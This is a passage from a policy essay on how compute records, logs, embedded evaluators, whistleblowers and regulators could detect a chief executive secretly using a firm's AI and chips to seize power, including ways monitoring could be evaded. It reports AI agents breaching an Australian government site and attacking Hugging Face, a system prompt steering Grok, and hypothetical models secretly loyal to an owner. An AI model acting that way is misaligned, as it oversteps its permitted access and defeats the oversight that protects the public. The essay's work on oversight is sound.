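| Compute budget by purpose | The firm's finance and infrastructure teams | Yes, by relabelling projects; the total is harder to change |
| Customers' use and payments | The firm, with matching records at customers and payment companies | Paid use is hard to invent; free use is easier |
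| Logs of internal use | The firm's system administrators | Yes, unless outsiders receive a copy or a fingerprint as the firm makes them |
| Code and training data | The firm's research teams | Yes, by keeping a secret project's files somewhere else |

If the firm rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the cloud provider has records that the firm's executives cannot alter. But the provider may know only that the firm is using all one million chips, because the firm decides how to divide them among its projects.

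#### Workload classification

In workload classification, an observer uses signals such as power draw and network traffic to infer what kind of work a group of chips is doing. The power simulations described earlier suggest how well this could work against an operator who falsely declares that the chips run only inference but does not disguise the training.

The firm might divide its million chips into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, give each block its own power meter, and declare that every block is serving customers when 50 are training a secret model. If the simulated rates of 96% detection and 1% false alarms held for each block, the test would flag 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag nine or ten of the other 950. Inspectors could then examine fewer than 60 blocks instead of 1,000.

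The firm could defeat this test by declaring the 50 blocks as research, which is normal work for an AI firm. The activity on the blocks would then match the declaration. Classification can expose a false declaration about the type of work, but it can't distinguish a secret training run from an ordinary one.

Power monitoring is even less useful for detecting secret inference, because power readings do not show what a model's copies are working on. Training and inference are also becoming harder to distinguish, because in reinforcement learning the model's many attempts at a task are inference.

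An inspector would have to look at the content of the work to learn its purpose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce an international ban on certain AI research. They include monitoring what people ask models to do, reviewing training data and allowing chips to run only approved models. Some are not ready for use. All are meant for governments that have agreed to a halt, so a firm that is free to do research would probably resist the more intrusive ones.

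AI-assisted code review might be more acceptable. An AI would read a firm's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Scher points out that inspectors must make sure the review happens every time it should, and that the reviewing AI must be competent and hard to fool. An executive could also leave the secret project out of the files the AI reads.

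#### Compute budgets

A compute budget divides a firm's chips among purposes such as training new models, running experiments, serving customers and helping its own staff. Outsiders can only roughly estimate this split. Press reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Such estimates cannot reveal a diversion of 5%, but they suggest that an executive would hide one among the experiments, a large category with no fixed content. Few outsiders could judge whether a particular experiment made sense. If half of the firm's compute went to research, the 50,000 chips would be a tenth of the research budget.

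An inspector could make the budget more useful by asking for chip-hours instead of FLOP. A chip-hour is one chip assigned for one hour, however efficiently it works. A firm with a million chips would have to account for 24 million chip-hours a day, so it could no longer hide the diverted 1.2 million by reporting lower utilisation. It might claim that the missing chips were broken or waiting for work. But chips in that state draw much less power, so a meter on that part of the building would show that they were running.

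A budget that adds up can still be misleading if executives choose the labels. They could call the secret project "security testing" or "confidential research" and restrict access to it. The inspector would then need to know which model each project produced, who approved the project and who uses the model.

Some valuable research would be too small to appear in any budget. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models. Researchers developed about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP, which the diverted chips could perform in 50 seconds. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a firm usually has to test them again with far more compute, which a budget could reveal.

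#### Customer records and internal logs

An executive could try to pass off the secret work as serving customers, but real customer use would also appear in sales records. Suppose the firm's main model has 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the diverted chips could produce 100 million tokens per second, or 8.6 trillion a day. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, those tokens should bring in about $17 million a day. Inference often uses chips less efficiently than training, but even at a quarter of that utilisation, the missing sales would exceed $4 million a day.

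A financial auditor could compare the compute the firm assigns to paying customers with what those customers bought. The firm would struggle to invent sales on this scale, because there would be no matching payments. It could more easily attribute the secret work to free users, whose numbers the firm counts itself. An inspector would therefore need to check a sample of free accounts.

Logs of internal use are the most direct evidence of purpose, because they can record who used a model, what they asked it to do and what it did. They should also include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that an employee who could change the system prompt could tell a model to always act in that employee's interest. It mentions a public case in which xAI's Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald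 Trump of spreading misinformation, which an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed.

But the firm creates these logs, and an administrator acting on the chief executive's orders could delete them. To guard against this, the firm could send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs. If somebody later altered the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint. Nobody can read the logs from the fingerprint, so the firm's secrets stay protected. Fingerprints do not help if the secret project's copies never write to the logs. To find those copies, the inspector would have to compare the logs with the chip-hours and ask what the chips were doing during any hours the logs don't account for.

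### Evaluators inside the firm

People who work in the building could ask that question. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models from a distance. When the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the model and read its step-by-step reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

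Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests can come too late. A model may cause harm inside the firm long before its release, and much depends on the firm's procedures, which nobody can learn about by questioning a model. These reasons apply even more strongly to a power grab, because the model might never be released. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument, since it offers the kind of evaluation it recommends.

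In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his firm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Later that month, executives of six companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the document's steps as voluntary.

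Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and promising access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to watch training and talk to staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the firms they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

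By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell doubted that six people could audit a frontier firm. Reading all the internal documents would take up most of their time, and large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He still thought the arrangement was better than nothing. For detecting a secret project, the number of evaluators may matter less than whether they can choose what to look at. A single evaluator with access to the list of jobs running on the chips could notice that 50,000 chips were being used for something unexplained.

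OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have much narrower tasks.

| Assessor | What it studies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first; a study of monitoring may follow |
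| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; a longer study planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI calls this "deep access". In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says assessors can see some of the source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models that its own researchers use. But Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, and critics think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

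OpenAI's restrictions on assessors talking to staff would matter most in a search for a secret project. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who suspected the leadership would therefore have good reason not to approach Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

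Publication is also limited. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results on internal-only models, which matter most here. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

The agreements contain some protection against concealment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo Research simply because it was unfavourable. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings, including those on internal-only models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could use them if it were willing to confront the chief executive, and outsiders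 might learn from the published refusals where to look.

Still, these assessments test for a different danger, AI that disobeys its developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas in which its team will examine whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. A model that faithfully helped the chief executive seize power could pass, because it would not be disobeying anyone. The assessors might come across evidence of a plot by accident, particularly in the records of internal use, but OpenAI decides which models and periods they examine.

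An evaluation aimed at power grabs would need different access. The evaluators would need the complete list of models, records of which jobs run on which chips, and the names of everyone who can use each model. They would also need the right to talk to any employee in private and to report concerns outside the firm without its permission.

### Auditors and whistleblowers

If evaluators are present only for a temporary pilot, an executive could wait until they had gone. Scher proposes that the authorities, not the company, place full-time auditors in high-risk AI firms. A good precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor placed by the authorities has a right to be there and does not depend on the firm for a contract. By contrast, under the yearly audits that Illinois will require from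 2028, the firm will hire its own auditor.

Scher also suggests regular attestations, in which at least five employees from different divisions each declare that the firm is doing no banned research. A similar declaration could cover compute, with the heads of infrastructure, finance and security each required to sign that they know what every large block of chips is being used for. A chief executive could still lie to them or persuade them to lie, but would have to deceive or persuade more people, each with a personal reason to ask questions before signing.

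Whistleblowers can act without an inspector's help, and they may know what a project is for, which no power reading can reveal. An engineer might have seen the instructions given to a model or heard why the firm's best system was suddenly off limits. Scher recommends secure, anonymous channels and strong incentives to use them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

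That model would need a new law behind it. The SEC can share a penalty because someone has broken a rule, but a firm that secretly uses its own chips for its own purposes may not have broken any. The same gap weakens legal protection for employees who report such use. California's SB 53 forbids firms to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, but it covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips may not qualify, and even a safety researcher would have to fit a suspected power grab into the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

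Recent events at OpenAI may also discourage people from speaking. In the autumn of 2026, the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with external assessors. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, but the dismissals may deter potential whistleblowers either way, because an employee who suspects a plot will often need confidential information to prove it.

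All these human channels depend on someone other than the conspirators knowing about the project, which becomes less likely as AI replaces staff.

### What firms should disclose, and to whom

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that AI developers share three kinds of information: what their models can do, what rules the models are meant to follow, and how the firm is using its compute. Sharing all three would make a secret project harder to hide than sharing any one. A firm that disclosed only its compute use could hide a huge advance in software, and one that disclosed only its models' abilities could hide what it uses them for. The rules matter because a model could have instructions to obey the chief executive even when the law or the firm's policies forbid it. The paper also recommends that firms give several independent parties access to their strongest AI, so that no small group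 has exclusive access.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* makes a related proposal for models that a firm uses internally. Before using a model, the firm would give cleared employees and the relevant government agencies a written report on the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. Governments might offer energy or better security in return. A technical team and an oversight board, both within the firm, would supervise internal use. They could restrain a careless manager, but a chief executive who appointed their members could probably get around them, so the reports to government would be the stronger check.

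Trade secrets rule out publishing everything, and a single agency should not be the only reader, so the information could go to different groups according to how sensitive it is:

- The public could see the firm's total number of chips, a rough division of chip-hours among research, training, customers and internal use, and the rules for its models.
- A government regulator and a legislative committee could see the abilities of every major model, released or not, and the chip-hours spent on each large project.
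- Resident auditors could see the job records and internal logs behind those figures, and could compare them with power readings and customer payments.
- The firm's board could see all of this, including who has access to each internal model and any exceptions to its safeguards.

In the example of the firm with a million chips, the regulator could then ask what the missing 1.2 million chip-hours a day were for. To avoid the question, the chief executive would have to invent projects to fill the gap and support them with false job records and perhaps false signatures.

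## Acting on a warning in time

A regulator who notices that 1.2 million chip-hours a day are missing from a firm's accounts has not yet stopped anything. The regulator must confirm that the gap has no innocent explanation, decide whether the evidence justifies intervening, and find somebody with the power to intervene. Each step takes time, and the secret project carries on meanwhile. Whether the warning is useful depends on two quantities:

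lead time = last moment when intervention would work − moment of the usable warning

response time = time to confirm + time to decide + time to act

Intervention succeeds only if the warning leaves enough time to respond. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point about a possible AI treaty between the United States and China. If inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard, counting a warning as early only if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

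### A timeline for one secret project

The chief executive who diverts 50,000 of his firm's million chips could start just after the firm files a quarterly report. He would then spend 58 days training the firm's best model further, with 10^26 FLOP, and about two months using it, so intervention after day 120 would come too late.

Assume also that the next report truthfully shows the missing chip-hours. The firm takes 37 days to answer questions and clarify its answers, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have allowed. The government then takes two weeks to decide and two more to act, which makes the response time 65 days. These durations are guesses, since nobody knows how long a real power grab would take.

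| How often the firm reports | Warning arrives | Lead time if day 120 is the deadline | Lead time if day 60 is the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | Day 91 | 29 days | None |
| Every month | Day 30 | 90 days | 30 days |
| Every week | Day 7 | 113 days | 53 days |
| Immediately | Day 0 | 120 days | 60 days |

With quarterly reports and a deadline of day 120, the government would finish responding on day 156, more than a month late. With monthly reports, it would finish 25 days early. If the firm started on a random day, the next quarterly report would arrive early enough about 60% of the time, but a chief executive who knows the filing dates can choose a start date that makes the report arrive too late.

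The last column shows the case where better algorithms or automated research halve the length of the project. Even an immediate warning would then give the government only 60 days for a response that takes 65, so no reporting schedule is fast enough. The government would also have to respond faster, most obviously by giving the firm less than 37 days to explain itself.

Quarterly reporting also looks slow compared with the measured pace of AI progress. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, including those in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*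 (both 2026). At METR's rate, the length would double between one quarterly report and the next, and at the slower rate it would grow by about 70%. Over the 156 days in the example, it would grow 3.4-fold at METR's rate and 2.4-fold at the slower rate.

These task lengths are an imperfect measure of danger. METR's tests are mostly software work, whereas a power grab might also depend on persuasion, political judgement or manufacturing. A model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for a plot that a single mistake could expose. The danger also depends on how many copies the firm can run and how far ahead it is, since no developer would gain an advantage if all their models improved at the same pace. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that level by spring 2026.

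### Why most warnings would be false

Most unexplained gaps in a firm's records will have innocent causes. Suppose regulators examine 1,000 sets of records, each covering one firm for one quarter, and exactly one set conceals a power grab. Their test catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

real cases flagged: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

innocent firm-quarters flagged: 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

share of flags that are real: 0.9 ÷ 50.85 ≈ 1 in 57

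All these rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common plots are. If only one firm-quarter in 10,000 concealed a power grab, about one flag in 560 would be real.

Although only one flag in 57 would be correct, regulators could investigate every one. If ten firms file every quarter, 1,000 firm-quarters take 25 years, so there would be about two flags a year. Regulators could question the firm each time, but if they shut it down each time, they would almost always be wrong, and courts and politicians would soon stop believing them.

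A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the regulator also checks customers' payments, and this test has the same error rates. Both tests would flag the real case 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and an innocent firm-quarter 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), or about 2.5 of the 999 innocent cases. About one in four double flags would then be real. If a third independent test had the same error rates, about six in seven triple flags would be real. But at least one of the first two tests would miss the real case 19% of the time, so a regulator should not drop an inquiry just because the second source looks normal.

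Truly independent sources are hard to find. A firm's compute budget and its job records both come from the firm, so an honest but unusual arrangement, such as classified work for the military, could make both look suspicious. If the second test also flagged half of the first test's false alarms, only about one in 32 of the cases flagged by both tests would be real. Electricity meter readings, a cloud provider's bills and an engineer's testimony are stronger evidence together because they come from different people. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, from satellite images and customs records to interviews with developers' staff, and recommend combining them because they expect the strengths of some to cover the weaknesses of others.

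A government can match its response to the evidence. One flag might justify questions, and a second, independent flag might justify an inspection. An order to stop would require evidence of the project's purpose. Daley wants an AI treaty to escalate in a similar way, with a rapid procedure for challenging a suspect and penalties that start with closer inspection.

Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and statistics cannot settle that. Daley gives the example of talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. A firm under suspicion could also exploit such doubt by demanding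 proof that no inspector could supply. This would be harder if the law set the standard of evidence before any case arose.

### How long a real warning took

An accident in 2026 shows how long a warning can take to arrive even when nobody is plotting. On June 18, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, reached non-public files on an Australian government website for health statistics. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Emails and text messages released in November show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts it day by day.

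| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent reaches the files | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline | 89 |
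| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| September 24 | The prime minister tells the public | 98 |

OpenAI was responsible for 84 of the 89 days before the website went offline. It took up to 55 days to find the incident in a review of billions of agent runs. It told the agency 29 days later and attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

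OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have reported the breach much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already promised to investigate why the government's own systems missed the breach.

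The government was quicker, but OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until four days after the website went offline.

A legal duty to report might not have prevented the delay. Services Australia must notify the privacy regulator of serious data breaches, but a federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that 117 of the agency's 165 notices came at least 50 days after it knew of the breach.

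Since the breach was an accident, and ministers called its impact relatively minor, it is weak evidence about plots. It does show that a leading AI firm can fail for weeks to notice what one of its agents has done, and that staff may delay a report until they are sure of the facts. It doesn't show that compute monitoring would have helped, because one research task uses far too little compute to appear in a chip count. The delay could be shorter or longer in a coup. Officials would probably react faster to evidence of a coup than to a breach of a statistics website, but plotters would not report themselves to the government.

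The aftermath suggests that confirming a warning could also be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before Kwon testified that it was using about 7,000 chips, at more than $500,000 a day, to review some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. Investigators who wanted to search a firm's logs without its help might need similar computing power, and they would first have to stop the firm from altering the logs.

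### Who could intervene

#### The European Commission

On paper, the European Commission has broad powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrective measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, those measures include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it or recalling it. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

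The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set out detailed procedures. When the Commission evaluates a model, it may request the same access that the firm's employees have, including to the model weights. It may also make the firm switch off any logging that would show what the inspectors looked at, which would help hide their suspicions from the chief executive. A firm facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, but in an urgent case the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings.

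So far, the Commission has mainly requested information. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both firms gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

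These powers might not reach a secret model. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A model that a chief executive used only in California might never affect that market. Withdrawing it from the market would achieve nothing, since it was never on sale. The Commission could ask for other measures, but would first have to establish its authority over the model. Christoph adds that the unit responsible for the most advanced models is small.

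#### American agencies and courts

The fastest intervention of 2026 came from the US Commerce Department, which on June 12 ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic abruptly disabled both. The department lifted the order on June 30. It had acted on a partner's report of a way around Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) notes that CNN identified the partner as Amazon, which also supplies Anthropic with computing power.

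A government with a suitable legal tool can therefore take a frontier model away from its users very quickly. But the order covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A chief executive with a secret project could have complied and continued the project with American staff, or alone. The order might have helped him by removing some potential witnesses.

Other American authorities have been slower, and their investigations concern consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October over the safety incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before. Subpoenas and lawsuits could expose a secret project, but they usually take months.

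Courts can stop a firm within days by issuing a temporary order, and they can restrain the government too. In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the label but a federal judge later paused it. Court reviews like these protect a firm from officials who misuse a warning, but they could also delay action when the warning is right.

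S.5061, the Senate bill that would create a register of frontier models, would add little power to stop a project. According to King & Spalding, firms could release a model without the National Security Agency's approval and would not have to fix problems the agency found. The minimum fine for withholding access would be $100,000 a day. At $2 per H100-hour, renting the 50,000 diverted chips would cost $2.4 million a day, so a firm able to run the project could easily afford that fine.

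#### Suppliers and the electricity grid

If a firm rents its chips, the cloud provider could stop a project faster than any regulator, because it controls the machines. But the provider would lose one of its largest customers, possibly one it has invested in, and might face a lawsuit if the suspicion proved wrong. It would be much more likely to act if a court or regulator ordered it to. Without an order, it may be more useful as a source of warnings, as Amazon reportedly was in June.

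A chipmaker can refuse to sell a firm more chips, but those already installed will keep working. Similarly, the authorities that control connections to the electricity grid can delay a new data center by refusing to connect it, but the chief executive in the example doesn't need a new one. Disconnecting a working data center would cut off innocent customers, and its backup generators might keep part of it running.

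### Confidential and public warnings

All these powers depend on somebody choosing to use them. If a warning goes to one official in confidence, that official can stop it from going any further.

The official may simply be passive. In Australia, the agency's head of security wanted OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have had good reasons, since his team was still checking the systems. But a similar agreement about a suspected power grab would leave only the firm and one agency able to act.

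An official might also side with the firm, particularly if the government depends on its AI or shares its aims. The FTC's chairman, for example, sits on a White House AI task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with advancing American industry than with regulating AI. That is a reason not to rely on a single recipient for warnings, though it doesn't show that the firms have captured the FTC, which did subpoena them.

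Public reports can reach people with their own reasons to act. Rivals know how much compute different kinds of work need and would have much to lose if a competitor seized power. Journalists can find former employees, and opposition politicians can demand documents.

Publicity may have made the Australian government act faster. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that on September 16, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving AI but apparently left out the Australian breach. Two days later, a member of the responsible minister's staff told the agency about those reports and asked whether OpenAI would publish the breach too. The prime minister's office learned of the breach the next day. The timing does not prove that fear of publicity caused the briefing, but the staff were plainly worried that OpenAI would go public first. The emails became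 public because a senator asked for them.

Publishing every suspicion would be unfair to firms, because if one flag in 57 is a real plot, the other 56 would cast suspicion on an innocent firm. It could sometimes be dangerous too, because it could prompt real plotters to hurry or destroy evidence. It might be better to publish basic compute figures routinely but keep suspicions confidential for a short, fixed period. A regulator could send each flag to a second agency and to a legislative committee that includes the opposition. After 30 days, the regulator would publish the flag with the firm's explanation, unless a court agreed to a longer delay.

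Sending a warning to several recipients makes inaction less likely. If two agencies and a committee each had a 30% chance of doing nothing, and their failures were independent, all three would fail to act only 2.7% of the time. The real figure would be higher if one party controlled all three, which is why automatic publication matters.

Whistleblowers need a similar deadline for a response. In August, the AI Office opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says their reports will be kept confidential. But an engineer who heard nothing for a month could not tell whether the office was investigating or had set the report aside, and would have to decide whether to risk going to the press.

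## How far visibility restrains an owner whose AI obeys

An engineer can warn the press about a secret project only if she knows about it, and she is unlikely to know once obedient AI does her job. The AI's owner, meaning whoever controls it, usually a chief executive, would then have one restraint fewer. Whether compute visibility could make up for the loss depends on an argument with five steps:

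1. Owners now depend on staff who can refuse or leak, and they cannot be sure that their AI would serve them in a power grab.
2. Obedient AI weakens both restraints.
3. The remaining restraints lie outside the firm: the law, rivals and public force.
4. Compute visibility stops nobody by itself, and helps only by informing people who can.
5. Visibility therefore restrains the owner of an obedient AI only as far as those people are able and willing to act.

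### How staff and doubt restrain owners today

Forethought gives examples of how leaders depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, whistleblowers expose companies, and even autocrats have to keep the army's support. It also cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals alerted the whole country.

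The risk that people will refuse to take part restrains a plot less when it needs few of them. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A few trusted engineers might run a secret project at an AI firm if their colleagues asked no questions. Obedient AI therefore removes more restraint when a project would otherwise need many people and more of them would object.

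Owners also have reason to doubt their AI. The OpenAI agent that reached non-public Australian files had been asked only to research medical spending. A chief executive could hardly trust such an agent to keep a plot secret. Forethought points out that plotters must work out in advance which soldiers would support them, and may have to do the same with AI. If a military AI's developers never trained it on coup attempts, perhaps nobody knows how it would react to one.

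It is much safer for an owner to ask an AI for help with a power grab than to ask a colleague. A colleague might report him, but he can test copies of his AI in private and have the model retrained if they refuse. Doubt about whether the AI will obey therefore restrains him only while it is unreliable or somebody else controls how the firm trains and tests it.

### Whether outside restraints would last

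Obedient AI could also weaken the law, rivals and public force as restraints on its owner. Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to lose much of their effect if AI can do the strikers' work. It also suggests that governments might need their citizens less. Governments that live off oil and other resources often become less accountable to taxpayers, and one that lived off taxes on AI firms might too. If armies replace soldiers with machines, there will be fewer soldiers to refuse an order. None of this has happened on a large scale, so these restraints are probably stronger now than they will be later.

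Visibility cannot replace these restraints. A power reading may discourage an owner who knows others will see it, but only if he expects them to act on it.

### A simple model of deterrence

If nobody inside the firm stands in the way, two things must go right for outsiders to stop a power grab:

chance of being stopped = chance of timely detection × chance of an effective response

Suppose one country has excellent compute reporting but a weak and divided government. It detects 90% of power grabs in time, but stops only 20% of those it detects. Another country detects only half in time, but stops 80% of those.

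0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

The country with worse reporting stops more than twice as many power grabs as the other, which stops 18% of attempts. Detecting every attempt would raise the second country's share only to 20%, while raising its response rate from 20% to 40% would double the share to 36%.

Human staff add another chance of stopping a project, because they can refuse to work on it even if no outsider ever hears of it:

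chance of being stopped = 1 − (1 − chance that staff stop it) × (1 − detection × response)

The table shows what obedience changes, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Staff stop it | Timely detection | Effective response | Chance of being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Obedient AI | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Obedient AI and better compute visibility | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

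With obedient AI, an owner no longer depends on staff who could refuse. Detection is less likely because fewer people can leak, and an effective response is less likely too. A court can order a firm to switch off its chips, but somebody in the building has to do it, and the owner can use his AI to fight the order. Compute visibility directly improves only detection. It can also give officials more time and better evidence for a response, but it cannot make them act.

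Whether a given chance of being stopped deters an owner depends on what he stands to gain and lose. If he simply weighs the two, he will hold back when

chance of being stopped > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the owner would lose four times as much from failure as he would gain from success, the threshold for deterring him is a 20% chance of being stopped. A 40% chance would then deter him, but an 18% chance would not. If the loss and the gain were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and neither chance would deter him.

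At first, an owner whose secret project is noticed may be able to abandon it and lose almost nothing, because a firm that secretly uses its own chips may not be breaking any law. A law against concealing large internal projects would make the consequences of being caught more serious, so the same amount of visibility would deter him more.

Real people don't calculate so neatly. Forethought gives the example of a leader who considers a coup only after an AI without safeguards tells him that a coup would best serve his aims. The AI could also help him estimate his chances, perhaps more accurately than the government could.

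### Two models with the same compute record

Compute records cannot show whom an AI serves. Under the formula given earlier, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes:

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula counts tokens regardless of their content. A firm could train two models of this size on equal amounts of text, one to serve its users honestly and the other to secretly favour the chief executive. Both would need the same chips for the same number of hours and would cost the same to run. An inspector with perfect compute records for both could not tell them apart without examining the models or their training material.

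### Audits for hidden loyalties

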